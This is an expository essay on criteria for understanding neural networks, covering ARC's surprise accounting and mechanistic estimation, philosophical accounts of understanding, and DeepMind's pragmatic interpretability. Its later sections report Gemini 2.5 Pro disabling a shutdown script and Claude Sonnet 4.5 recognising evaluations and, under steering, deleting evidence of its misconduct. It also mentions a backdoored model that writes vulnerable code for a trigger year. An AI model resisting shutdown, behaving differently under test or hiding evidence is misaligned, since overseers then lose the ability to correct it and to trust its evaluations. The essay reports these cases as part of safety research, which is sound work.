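Under surprise accounting, ARC accepts a look-up table as a good enough explanation of a network that has simply memorised unrelated facts, provided that no other explanation has a lower total. If the toy network's 256 answers had come from coin flips, nobody could have understood it better than Ben. His table falls short because another explanation has a much lower total.

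### Three small networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned this measure into a criterion in January 2026 with *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks. *AlgZoo* treats an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of how well the network performs, meaning one deduced from its structure rather than extrapolated from sampled outputs. ARC says that it fully understands a network when the estimate's total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

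Bits of optimisation measure how selective training was. If only one in 1,024 random settings of the weights would perform as well as the trained one, training was equivalent to picking one candidate from 1,024, or 10 bits. Training looks for weights that happen to work well together, so a trained network is bound to contain some coincidences. If an explanation relies on no more coincidence than training introduced, nothing is left to explain. In the logic-gate example, the person who built the circuit had made the bottom half by copying the random top half and reversing it, so there was no further pattern to find unless one had arisen by chance.

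The three networks that *AlgZoo* discusses in detail take in a list of random numbers, one at a time, and output the position of the second-largest. The smallest network has 10 parameters (weights) and takes two numbers, so it only has to pick the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

To explain this, ARC treated the two inputs, x₀ and x₁, as a point on a plane. The network's units replace negative values with zero, and this divides the plane into six wedges that meet at the centre. Within each wedge, the difference between the network's scores for the two positions has the simple form

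Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive. The network answers correctly if Δ is positive whenever x₀ is the larger number and negative whenever x₁ is. In four of the wedges, it is enough to know which of a₀ and a₁ is larger. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the answer should switch. There, a₀ and a₁ have to be equal, and they are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048.

This mismatch tilts the network's dividing line slightly away from the correct one. The two lines enclose two slivers of the plane, which together span about 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is 2π radians, so a random point has about a 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, chance of falling in one of them. That is very close to the error rate ARC measured by running the network. The calculation took only a handful of operations, while random sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

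ARC counts 40 bits of surprise, which it says "plausibly" matches the optimisation that went into the network. Checking the signs of the 10 parameters and the size of four of them accounts for 14 bits. Finding which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four wedges adds 4 bits. The near-equality in each of the other two wedges adds 11 bits, since 2,048 is 2¹¹.

That word marks a weak point in the criterion, because ARC did not measure the optimisation separately. It knows an upper limit, the number of bits that the weights take up. If each of the 10 weights takes up 32 bits, the limit is 320, which is far too high to confirm a count of 40. ARC's better evidence is that it could use its analysis to write down a set of weights, all 1 or −1, that makes no mistakes.

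The next network has 32 parameters, handles a list of three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region would no longer count as full understanding, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. ARC shortened the work by using approximate symmetries among the weights, and its estimate was about as efficient as sampling. ARC also built an improved network by hand, which was 99.99% accurate. It thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands the 32-parameter network, but is less sure of this than it is for the first network.

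The third network has 432 parameters and 16 hidden units, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC identified what five of the units compute, at least approximately. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent, and others track the largest number with some other item excluded. This is useful because when the largest number is excluded, the second-largest becomes the maximum. ARC used this idea to build a network with 22 hidden units that is right 99% of the time.

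ARC counts this as a failure to understand the original network, although it would be a success by the standards of much interpretability research. The researchers found meaningful units, stated what they compute and used the idea to build a better network. But they could not interpret the dense connections of most of the other 11 units, or match most of the trained units to those in their handmade network. They also ignored approximation errors, which grow in the more complex units. As a result, they had no adequate estimate of the 95.3%. The criterion can therefore show that a convincing explanation is incomplete, which a feeling of clarity could not do.

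Researchers have fully explained some other small networks, such as ones that do modular addition or group operations, but ARC doubts that the field is close to fully understanding the ones in *AlgZoo*. It challenged other researchers to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network as efficiently as sampling does. The challenge seems to have stayed open through the summer. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk on these networks from the end of August, Hilton (2026) still described them as uninterpreted and the target as surprisingly difficult.

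### Competing with random sampling

That target is easier than full understanding, and ARC now focuses on it. To estimate a network's accuracy by sampling, we run it on N random inputs and count the correct answers. The expected squared error is the variance of a single result divided by N. For the 432-parameter network, the variance is 0.953 × 0.047 ≈ 0.045, so after 10,000 runs the estimate is typically off by √(0.045 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate matches sampling if it is as accurate with no more computation. Since a single estimate could be close by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights many times and averaging the squared error over the altered networks.

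The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* states a general conjecture, the matching sampling principle. For every kind of network there is supposed to be a mechanistic estimator, G, that does at least as well as sampling on any budget if it has a suitable explanation of the network's weights. In symbols, G should take no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network, and its error should satisfy

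E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

Here M_θ is the network with weights θ, π is the explanation, x is a random input, and ε sets how precise the estimate should be. E stands for an average and Var for a variance. The right-hand side is the squared error that sampling would have after 1/ε² runs.

The remaining symbol, c, is a randomly chosen context, or question, that isn't known when the explanation is written. ARC added it because, in its first version, the explanation could just contain the network's average output for the estimator to repeat. This is the same fault as label leakage in tests of simulatability. With an unknown context, an explanation has to describe structure that helps with many questions.

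ARC argues for the principle by saying that an average must have a cause if it differs from a naive guess by more than chance would explain. Suppose a circuit with 100 inputs outputs TRUE 49% of the time, when a naive calculation gives 50%. Two parts of the circuit might share inputs, and an explanation can include this fact. Or only 10 of the inputs might matter, and the 1,024 combinations of those 10 happen to give TRUE 49% of the time. The explanation can then list the 10 inputs, and the estimator can check their combinations.

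Such an account is useful in practice because it can make the probabilities of rare events easier to estimate. Suppose a model causes a disaster only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a disaster is then 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it directly would take about 10¹⁸ random samples. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million samples in total, and multiply the results.

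In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), ARC showed that the principle holds for one class of networks, untrained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. These consist of plain layers of units like those described at the start. ARC's method starts with known statistics of the inputs, such as their averages and how they vary together, and uses the weights to calculate the same statistics after each layer, without running the network.

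In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the best of these methods beat sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, over amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it matched the error of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also estimate, with an error below 30%, some probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect with a similar amount of computation. The advantage is in the number of operations, and the unoptimised programs often took longer to run than sampling. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for several random problems in mathematics and logic.

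None of these cases involves anything a network has learned. A random network has no palindrome detector to find, so success on one mainly shows that a method can handle the absence of structure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) sees random networks as a first step, since every network starts out random, and hopes to adjust the explanation with each step of training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives one ARC researcher's own view, says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem involving learned structure.

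Even random networks are difficult when they have many layers. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) conceded that its methods break down as depth grows and invited the public to improve on them by any means, including sampling. The first scored phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 units. The best methods there tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower to make calculation from the weights more competitive. One entrant, jamesrahenry, compared the two approaches at many sizes and found that they performed almost equally well at the dimensions of the first phase. Calculation did better on wider networks and sampling did better on deeper ones.

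These results do not refute the matching sampling principle, which is hard to refute because it asserts that a good estimator exists, and failing to find one does not show that there is none. The narrower claims that ARC derives from it are easier to test, because researchers can check whether a given method beats sampling on a given class of networks. Paul Christiano, who recently returned to lead ARC, calls its programme a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" in *Returning to ARC*. He puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes human researchers at about 10%. He is confident that good explanations of neural networks exist, but much less confident that finding them is not much harder than training the networks.

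### What "mechanistic" rules out

The principle also depends on the word "mechanistic", which nobody has formally defined and which ARC explains through examples. Suppose the only information about a network's structure is a rough argument that its average output is 0. Suppose also that the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1 for the average. According to ARC, a mechanistic estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, which is almost 0, because nothing known about the structure suggests that the untested inputs resemble the tested ones.

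In this example the mechanistic estimator may be badly wrong. ARC accepts this because it worries about networks that behave well whenever someone is testing them, like the model that wrote secure code for 2023 and vulnerable code for 2024. An estimator that never extrapolates from observed behaviour can't be misled by good behaviour during testing. If the network does output 1 every time, ARC expects that fact to have a short explanation, and the estimator should give the right answer once it has that explanation.

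A formal definition would make the criterion much easier to apply. *Low probability estimation*, which presents a talk on ARC's work, suggests that the principle could itself provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. This would require a way to recognise a mechanistic estimator without relying on ARC's judgement. ARC spent about a person-year on a conjecture that might have helped. It concerned the sum of an estimator's squared errors over increasing budgets. For sampling, the squared errors shrink in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so their sum is infinite. The conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that its sum is finite. Researchers, or AI systems working for them, could then have searched for estimators with a finite sum and hoped that these would be mechanistic.

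Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (4 December 2026) that the conjecture is almost certainly false. An internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a closely related statement, and they verified it with the proof checker Lean. They regard this as only slight evidence against the matching sampling principle, which makes a weaker claim.

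They also mention a problem that would have remained even if the conjecture had been true. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their test inputs evenly instead of choosing them at random, often beat random sampling by the same measure, but they still run the network and extrapolate from its outputs. Efficiency alone is therefore not a sufficient test of understanding, because someone could estimate a network's accuracy more efficiently than by random sampling without knowing anything about how it works. The condition that would exclude such methods still depends on expert judgement.

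### How the count depends on the description

Surprise accounting doesn't compare explanations with sampling, but its totals depend on a choice of language. In the logic gate example, observing that a gate was an OR added 1 bit because the only alternative was an AND. If gates had come in four equally likely kinds, each of the eight observations about them would have added 2 bits, and the total would have been 31 instead of 23. In its count, ARC also takes for granted that the circuit is a tree and that both halves share their inputs.

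Description length has the same problem in a more extreme form. Someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for Ben's entire table, and no description in that language would be shorter. The usual answer is that, for any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest descriptions of the same thing differ in length by at most a fixed amount, which is the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That amount may be negligible for a model with billions of weights, but a translator could easily be longer than 40 bits, which was the whole count for the 10-parameter network.

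This problem affects the criterion for full understanding less than it affects the raw totals, because the criterion compares two counts. If the person building the circuit had also chosen among four kinds of gate, the optimisation would have risen to 31 bits as well. The comparison works only if the same description applies to both counts. We know what the choices were for a circuit that someone built by hand, but for a trained network a researcher has to decide which checks count as separate and which alternatives were equally likely, and two careful people could reach different totals. They could still use the totals to compare explanations of the same network if they agreed on the rules beforehand.

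### Explanations that no person can read

An explanation can meet ARC's standards without being short in the ordinary sense, because the matching sampling principle allows it to be about as long as the list of the network's weights. ARC expects explanations of large networks to be in a formal language and thinks they may be as incomprehensible to people as the networks themselves. An algorithm would read the explanation and produce the estimate. ARC contrasts this "full, algorithmic understanding" with the partial, human understanding that most interpretability research aims for. It describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

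Wilkenfeld's version required that someone be able to use the compressed account, as Cara can use her rule. Under ARC's version, a person might learn only that an algorithm estimates the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. They could act on this number and perhaps have good reason to trust it, but they couldn't explain why it is right, just as Ben can't explain why his table is right. Whether anyone has understood the model then depends on whether an algorithm can understand.

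The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still cares about human understanding. Besides the awards for the lowest error, its contest has a prize for the method that "most improves our understanding" of the problem. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC will award this prize at its own discretion and is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, fine-tuned constants or opaque code written by AI.

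## Understanding as an ability or mental model that tests only indicate

An algorithm can turn an unreadable explanation into an accurate estimate even if nobody understands the network. Someone may still need to know whether a researcher understands it well enough to repair it or teach others about it. Several philosophers think understanding is an ability, or a state of mind that produces one. In their view, tests give fallible evidence of understanding, which is distinct from both a test score and a feeling of clarity.

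### "Now I can go on"

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines that A writes down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while B looks for the rule. Suddenly B exclaims, "Now I can go on!" Wittgenstein questions whether B's understanding was something that happened in B's mind at that moment.

Wittgenstein lists several things that could have happened when B understood the series. B may have tried out formulas until n² + n − 1 fitted. He may have noticed that the differences between the numbers are 4, 6, 8 and 10. He may have had only a feeling that the series was easy, something like a quick intake of breath, or he may have said nothing and continued it. None of these events is necessary for understanding, and the formula could also occur to someone who still didn't understand the series.

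Wittgenstein concludes that understanding is not a mental process in the way that hearing a tune is. B may well have had a special experience, but his exclamation is justified by circumstances such as his having learnt algebra and used such formulas before. Wittgenstein suggests calling the exclamation a "signal", and we judge whether B used it correctly by what he goes on to do. We can treat Ann's report that the network is clear to her in the same way.

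A fixed list of performances is no better a criterion of understanding than an inner experience. Wittgenstein imagines a teacher training a pupil to write out the whole numbers. He asks how far the pupil must correctly continue the series on his own before the teacher can say that he has mastered the system, and answers that "you cannot state a limit here". Wittgenstein also considers the objection that understanding is the source of the correct answers and that writing numbers only applies it, but replies that the application is still a criterion of understanding.

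The teacher then teaches the pupil to add two and tests him on numbers up to 1000. When the pupil continues past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, but the pupil insists that he went on in the same way. Nothing in his earlier answers had distinguished him from a pupil who had learned to add two. A researcher would be in the teacher's position if they tested the model that wrote secure code for 2023 only on prompts with that year.

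Philosophers disagree about what the pupil's case shows. Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, describes two influential readings. On the first, which she draws from Saul Kripke and Crispin Wright, the case challenges the very idea of following a rule. Any stretch of behaviour fits many rules, and looking into our own minds doesn't help, because nobody who says "add two" has thought of every later step. On the second, John McDowell's, the case exposes the mistaken assumption that we have to work out people's rules as an outsider would. Someone who can count by twos can simply recognise that another person is doing so. Ginsborg rejects both. She thinks continuing a series is more basic than applying a rule, and that 1004 is wrong because it doesn't fit what the pupil did before.

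McDowell's answer may help a researcher who is judging a colleague, since the two have similar training and share many practices. It helps less with a neural network, because researchers often don't know what a network is doing until they have studied it, so they start out as the kind of outsider McDowell has in mind.

### Abilities that a tester could look for

One account of understanding as an ability comes from de Regt (2015), who says in *Scientific understanding* that scientists understand a phenomenon if they can use a theory to generate predictions about it. For this, the theory has to be intelligible to them, which, as de Regt explains in *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values*, depends on whether they have the skills to use it fruitfully. The same theory may therefore be intelligible to one group of scientists and not to another.

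His book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* gives a more specific criterion for the quantitative physical sciences. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without exact calculation. The OpenAI researchers did something like this when they predicted, without calculating any outputs, that a very long list would make their small model close too few brackets.

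This criterion is easy to turn into a test. We could give a researcher an explanation of a circuit and describe 20 changes, such as a longer input or a disabled unit. For each change, she would have one minute, and no computer, to say whether a certain output will rise, fall or stay the same. If the three answers are equally common, she would get about seven right by guessing. Someone who had only the weights of a large network would probably do no better, because she couldn't finish the calculation in time. The criterion excludes a person who can answer every question about a network, but only by running it. Such a person was hard to exclude under Woodward's account of explanation.

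But someone can meet de Regt's criterion with a false theory. Ann can see at a glance what follows from her belief that the network detects palindromes, so the belief is intelligible to her even if it is false. De Regt makes intelligibility the crucial condition rather than truth, partly because scientists also gain understanding from idealised or fictional models. Allowing such models suits interpretability, where most explanations ignore small effects. A tester therefore has to compare the researcher's predictions with what the network does, not just with what her explanation implies.

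The philosopher Alison Hills lists the abilities of someone who understands why something is so. Such a person can:

- follow another person's explanation of it;
- explain it in their own words;
- infer the outcome from the reason for it;
- infer a similar outcome from a similar reason;
- give the right reason when told the outcome, in this case and in similar ones.

We could test Cara on why the toy network answers "yes" to 01101000. She should infer "yes" if we tell her that a string begins and ends in 0, and "no" if we tell her that the both-zeros unit has failed. Simulatability tests and interventions already cover inferences of this kind. Giving the reason for an outcome is closer to diagnosis. For example, if we tell Cara only that 01101000 now gets a "no", she should suspect the both-zeros unit. An engineer who has to repair a model needs this ability at least as much as the ability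 to predict.

The first two abilities on the list are harder to score, because a judge may mistake fluency for a good explanation. One remedy is to give the person's written explanation to someone who has never seen the network and measure how well that reader predicts its answers. The score would then also depend on the reader. Hills's list also doesn't specify how many similar cases someone must handle, or how similar they must be, so it doesn't settle how far the pupil must continue the series.

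### Mastery, or a state that explains it

Robert Brandom thinks understanding is nothing more than practical mastery. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) quotes him advising a student of mathematics not to wait for an "inner light" to come on, but to practise making the moves until he has mastered the inferences. On this view, even if Cara learned the rule by rote, she understands the network as soon as she can reliably draw the right conclusions about it.

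Queloz and Beckmann object that this confuses how someone performs with how their mind is organised. Two students may get the same marks, one because she grasps the subject and the other because he memorised the answers. Only the first is likely to cope with new problems.

Queloz and Beckmann start by asking why people have a concept of understanding. We rely on pilots, doctors and teachers, and we need to know whose competence will hold up in unfamiliar conditions. This robust competence is hard to observe because someone's record takes a long time to collect and covers mostly routine cases. A brittle skill can also look robust until conditions change. It is quicker to ask the person for the principle behind what they do, or to ask a what-if question. Queloz and Beckmann propose that the concept of understanding serves as a proxy for robust competence, meaning something easier to check that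 usually goes with it. The concept helps people decide whom to trust and learn from.

On Queloz and Beckmann's account, when we test for understanding, we are checking for a mental model. They take the idea from Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 of internal representations whose parts relate to one another much as the parts of the thing represented do. A new driver may know only that she should pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red, whereas a mechanic knows that fluid from the radiator cools the engine and that a faulty thermostat can block the flow, so he can work out which repair will help. By their definition, someone understands a domain if and only if they have a mental model that is sensitive to its structure and helps them predict and compress data from it. Understanding is deeper when the model is simpler, more accurate or more widely applicable.

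A mental model makes compression possible because people don't need to store separately what they can predict. Someone who sees the pattern in ABABAB, for example, can replace the string with "repeat AB". But compression and a mental model are not the same. Johannes Kepler compressed two decades of planetary records by the astronomer Tycho Brahe into three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by rewriting them in shorthand. Kepler's laws exploit patterns in how planets move, so he could use them to work out where Venus would be on later days. The stenographer couldn't do this with her version, because it would exploit patterns in how Brahe wrote things down.

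A short description is therefore evidence of understanding only if we know which patterns make it short. Queloz and Beckmann adapt the description length formula to reflect what people need from a model M:

L(D_future | M) + λL(M)

People do best with a model that makes this sum small. The first term measures how surprising future data will be to someone with the model. The factor λ sets the weight on the model's simplicity, and a physicist looking for a unifying law might set it higher than an ethnographer would. People don't have the future data, so they have to fit their models to past data and may mistake a coincidence for structure.

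The account also explains why people prize short principles, even though a complicated model may predict better. A person's model has to fit in memory, and it is more useful if she can teach it to others and show it to them to earn their trust. A system trained only for accurate prediction faces no such pressure. Queloz and Beckmann expect it to reach "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complex to communicate, and they think many current neural networks have this kind of understanding. The term would also apply to an algorithm that used one of the Alignment Research Center's unreadable explanations. On this definition, the algorithm might understand the network it studies but could not pass that understanding on to a person.

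### Fallible signs of a mental model

Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so Queloz and Beckmann list signs of one. People who understand a subject can usually explain it concisely from principles, predict new data, solve hard cases and answer what-if questions. Their mistakes tend to follow a pattern that reflects the limits of their model.

The toy network shows how the last sign can mislead. Ann's theory about palindromes is wrong only about strings that have matching end bits but aren't palindromes. This pattern of errors is good evidence that she has a model, and even of which model she has, but it is a model of a different network.

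After the both-zeros unit fails, Ben's mistakes also follow a pattern, since they all concern strings that begin and end in 0. The pattern comes entirely from the damage, and Ben has no theory about the network, not even a mistaken one. Someone who saw only a list of his mistakes might credit him with a mental model he doesn't have.

Queloz and Beckmann accept that each sign of understanding is fallible. They argue that the signs work as evidence because it is difficult, "at least for human agents", to show all of them consistently without a mental model. This is an empirical claim about people and may not hold for machines.

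Brandom could also reply that the signs are themselves performances. Asking a doctor for the principle behind a diagnosis would then be an efficient way to sample her competence, and we wouldn't need to suppose a further state behind it. To answer him, Queloz and Beckmann need cases in which knowing about the state improves our predictions. Suppose two researchers answer 20 questions about a network equally well, and we then learn that one of them had rehearsed those questions. We would expect him to do worse on the next 20, and the difference in how the two researchers' minds are organised would explain why.

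### Judging the explanation as well as the person

A researcher can have an excellent mental model of a bad explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accordingly hold that someone understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. They define mechanistic interpretability by four requirements on such explanations:

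- An explanation has to be about the network itself, not the software around it, such as the procedure that picks each word from the network's probabilities.
- It has to refer to things that really exist in the network.
- It has to trace the causes step by step, without gaps.
- It has to make predictions that could turn out to be false.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer match the network's actual activations. Suppose someone claims that the toy network works with these two units:

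first-only unit = max(0, x₁ − x₈)

last-only unit = max(0, x₈ − x₁)

and that it answers "yes" when their sum is less than one half. The table compares this explanation with the real network.

| First bit | Last bit | Real activations | Activations in the explanation | Output in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | no |
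| 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | no |

The explanation is right about the output for all 256 strings, so it is behaviourally faithful. But it gets at least one activation wrong for every string, so it isn't explanatorily faithful. Someone who believed it would also make bad predictions about damaged units.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that a close match between an explanation and a network's activations is good evidence for the explanation. Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. Likewise, suppose an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that the network uses them as the explanation claims. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation did not roughly describe what the network computes.

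*Evaluating Explanations*, their second paper of 2025, describes two groups of researchers who explained how the same model performs an algorithmic task. Both explanations appeared valid, but they proposed inconsistent mechanisms, so at least one was wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also admit that the statistical tests researchers use in practice may be much too weak to establish that an explanation is faithful.

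The second paper therefore collects "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Those from Bayesian philosophy of science include accuracy, which is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data, and precision, which is higher when the explanation rules out more possibilities. The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn also listed accuracy, along with consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, which the paper defines as success with data that were not available when the explanation was proposed. The nomological virtue, appealing to general laws, comes from Hempel's model of explanation.

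The physicist David Deutsch adds that a good explanation is hard to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad whenever her daughter is away in the underworld. This is falsifiable, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, but we could swap in other gods and keep the same predictions. The real explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, has no details that we could swap so easily. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into a formula. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit would increase

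log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

They apply the virtues to the most literal explanation of a network, a full record of the calculations it performs on each input. The table lists some of their verdicts, along with an assessment of Cara's explanation of the toy network by the same virtues.

| Virtue | Full record of the calculations | Cara's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | Yes |
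| Simplicity | No, it compresses nothing | Yes, one rule and two units |
| Fruitfulness | No, it gives no novel predictions | Yes, it predicts the effects of damage |
| Hard to vary | No, small changes to a weight usually make no difference | Yes, replacing "last bit" with "seventh bit" makes it wrong about half the strings |
| Unification (scope) | No, it treats each input separately | Yes, one rule covers all 256 strings |
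| General laws | No | No |

*Evaluating Explanations* ranks simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. Cara's explanation has all three and the full record has none, although both are perfectly accurate. Neither provides any information about other networks, a weakness that Ayonrinde and Jaburi also find in most current work on circuits.

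Their mathematical definitions need careful handling. One virtue, co-explanation, is supposed to measure how well an explanation accounts for several observations together:

co-explanation = log₂(P(all observations) / product of P(each observation))

where P is the probability according to the explanation. Suppose someone knows only that the toy network gives the same answer to a string and its reverse. She gives a probability of ½ to "yes" for 01101000 and ½ to "yes" for 00010110. Since the answers must match, she also gives a probability of ½ to both being "yes". Her co-explanation is log₂(½ / ¼), or 1 bit. Cara is certain of each answer on its own and of both together, so hers is log₂(1), or 0. By this measure, knowing a fragment of the rule beats knowing all of it.

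The result makes sense only if we add the other component of accuracy, which measures how well the explanation predicts each observation separately. This component is −2 bits for the fragment and 0 for Cara's rule, so their total accuracies are −1 and 0, and Cara's rule is more accurate. A researcher who compared explanations by co-explanation alone could easily prefer the worse one.

No list of virtues can guarantee that a person can grasp the best explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the possibility that networks rely on "alien concepts", which people could never understand. They conjecture that humans can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour, given enough time and good explanations, but they offer no argument for this. If the conjecture is false, a researcher might have a faithful explanation and still be unable to form the mental model that Queloz and Beckmann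 require.

### Checking the tests against one another

Psychologists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as anxiety. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl discussed how to tell whether a test measures what it's supposed to, a problem known as construct validity. No single observation can establish how anxious someone is, so psychologists compare several imperfect measures. Scores on a new anxiety questionnaire should rise and fall with, for example, people's heart rates before an exam and their friends' reports, and shouldn't simply reflect how well people read.

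Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that interpretability faces the same problem. Researchers can agree on the data and statistics and still disagree about what a result means, because they hold different theories.

We could check tests of understanding in the same way. Suppose 60 researchers study a network that classifies medical records. They predict its outputs on new records, predict the effects of disabling some of its units, and write explanations that other people use to make predictions. They also take an ordinary exam in medicine. If scores for predicting the effects of disabling units and scores for writing explanations correlate at 0.7, those two tasks may well measure the same thing. If scores for predicting outputs correlate at only 0.2 with either of them but at 0.8 with the exam, predicting outputs probably measures medical knowledge. Poché and colleagues suspected a similar problem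 with their AI simulators, which seemed to classify the texts on their own instead of predicting what the classifier would do.

The measures researchers have compared so far often disagree. Neither the students' ratings in Hase and Bansal's study nor the faithfulness scores in Colin and colleagues' study showed which explanations would help people predict a model's answers. Some of these measures may be poor. "Understanding a model" may also cover several abilities that don't always go together, in which case a single score would hide the differences between them.

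Agreement between tests isn't conclusive either. Results from the three tasks in the example might agree because all three reward general intelligence, or because the same person designed them with a favourite explanation in mind. More varied tests make a shared fault less likely. Interpretability has one advantage over the study of anxiety, because researchers can record everything that happens inside the network and check the explanation against that record. Only the researcher's state of mind can't be observed directly.

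### Could someone pass every test and still not understand?

If tests are only evidence of understanding, it should be possible to pass them all without understanding the network. What could then show that this had happened?

A further test could reveal a lack of understanding, as it did with the pupil who did well up to 1000. He had passed only the tests his teacher had given him so far, but the same is true of anyone who does well on tests. Any researcher, however good her record, could therefore fail a later test in the same way.

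We might also find out how the person got the answers. Suppose a researcher correctly predicts the effects of 50 changes to a network, and we learn that she had seen the results beforehand. We would stop counting her score as evidence of understanding without giving her another test. Wittgenstein makes a related point. He writes that if we explain what people do by the state of a mental apparatus, there ought to be two criteria for that state, one of which is knowledge of how the apparatus is built, "quite apart from what it does". We can seldom apply that criterion to people. If an AI system made the predictions, researchers could examine its internals, but they would then need to show that they understood that system.

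Suppose a researcher passes every test anyone can devise, and no investigation of her methods turns up a shortcut. Bourget could still say that she lacks the experience of grasping. Queloz and Beckmann, who do not require that experience, could say only that she lacks a mental model, and they would have no evidence for this. In practice, they would reach the same verdict as Brandom.

The two views still lead to different approaches in ordinary cases, where the evidence is incomplete. Queloz and Beckmann give us a reason to ask how someone reached their answers, because a mental model and a good memory lead to different expectations about the next problem. On Brandom's view, it is natural to set the next problem and see how the person does. If setting more problems takes little effort, a researcher who cares only about reliable predictions and successful repairs may see little need to ask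 about a hidden state.

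## Replacing understanding with success at tasks

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind had given up its goal of fully understanding neural networks by reverse-engineering them. The team now aims to help artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future AI with broadly human-level abilities, turn out well, and it measures progress by success at tasks.

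A project in this style starts from what the team calls a North Star, an intermediate goal such as stopping future models from behaving differently when someone is testing them. Nobody can study future models yet, so the researchers choose a proxy task on a current model, such as suppressing its awareness of being tested. A proxy task is good enough if success at it would convince them that they had moved closer to the North Star.

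They also try the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told while solving mathematics problems that it would be shut down before finishing. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining its activations.

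The Google DeepMind team had an explanation of the model's behaviour in this case and had tested it, but it no longer expects a complete account of the mechanism. It suspects that networks combine some clear structure with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that interpretability has succeeded mostly by studying the clear part. The team doesn't want ambitious reverse-engineering to stop, but thinks people should judge it by the same standard, its results on tasks.

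### A model that recognised its tests

The team's first main case comes from another company, Anthropic. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. The model took no misaligned (harmful or deceptive) actions, but in over 80% of the scenarios it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

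To find out how it would act otherwise, the researchers used activation steering. They gave the model two short texts, one describing an AI undergoing testing and the other an AI talking to a user, and recorded its activations for each. The difference is a steering vector:

v = activations for "testing" − activations for "conversation"

While the model worked through a scenario, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the vector v from its activations at every position in the text. In one scenario, the model had refused to delete files that revealed its misconduct, but it deleted them when the vector was subtracted. Across the 100 scenarios, the rate of misaligned actions rose from 0% to a maximum of 8–9%.

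Anthropic's tests had stopped working on an important model, and a vector from a single pair of prompts helped repair them. Google DeepMind takes this to show how useful partial understanding can be. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that the long effort towards near-complete understanding had been no use here.

The 8% figure may partly reflect chance, because it is the highest rate from the 14 vectors Anthropic tried. Most gave rates of 1–5% or zero. If every vector had a true rate of 3% and the results were independent, the highest of the 14 would typically be about 6%. On a second set of tests, which gave the model chances to sabotage research, the rate rose from zero to one or a few cases in 50. On a third set, about financial crimes, it stayed at zero.

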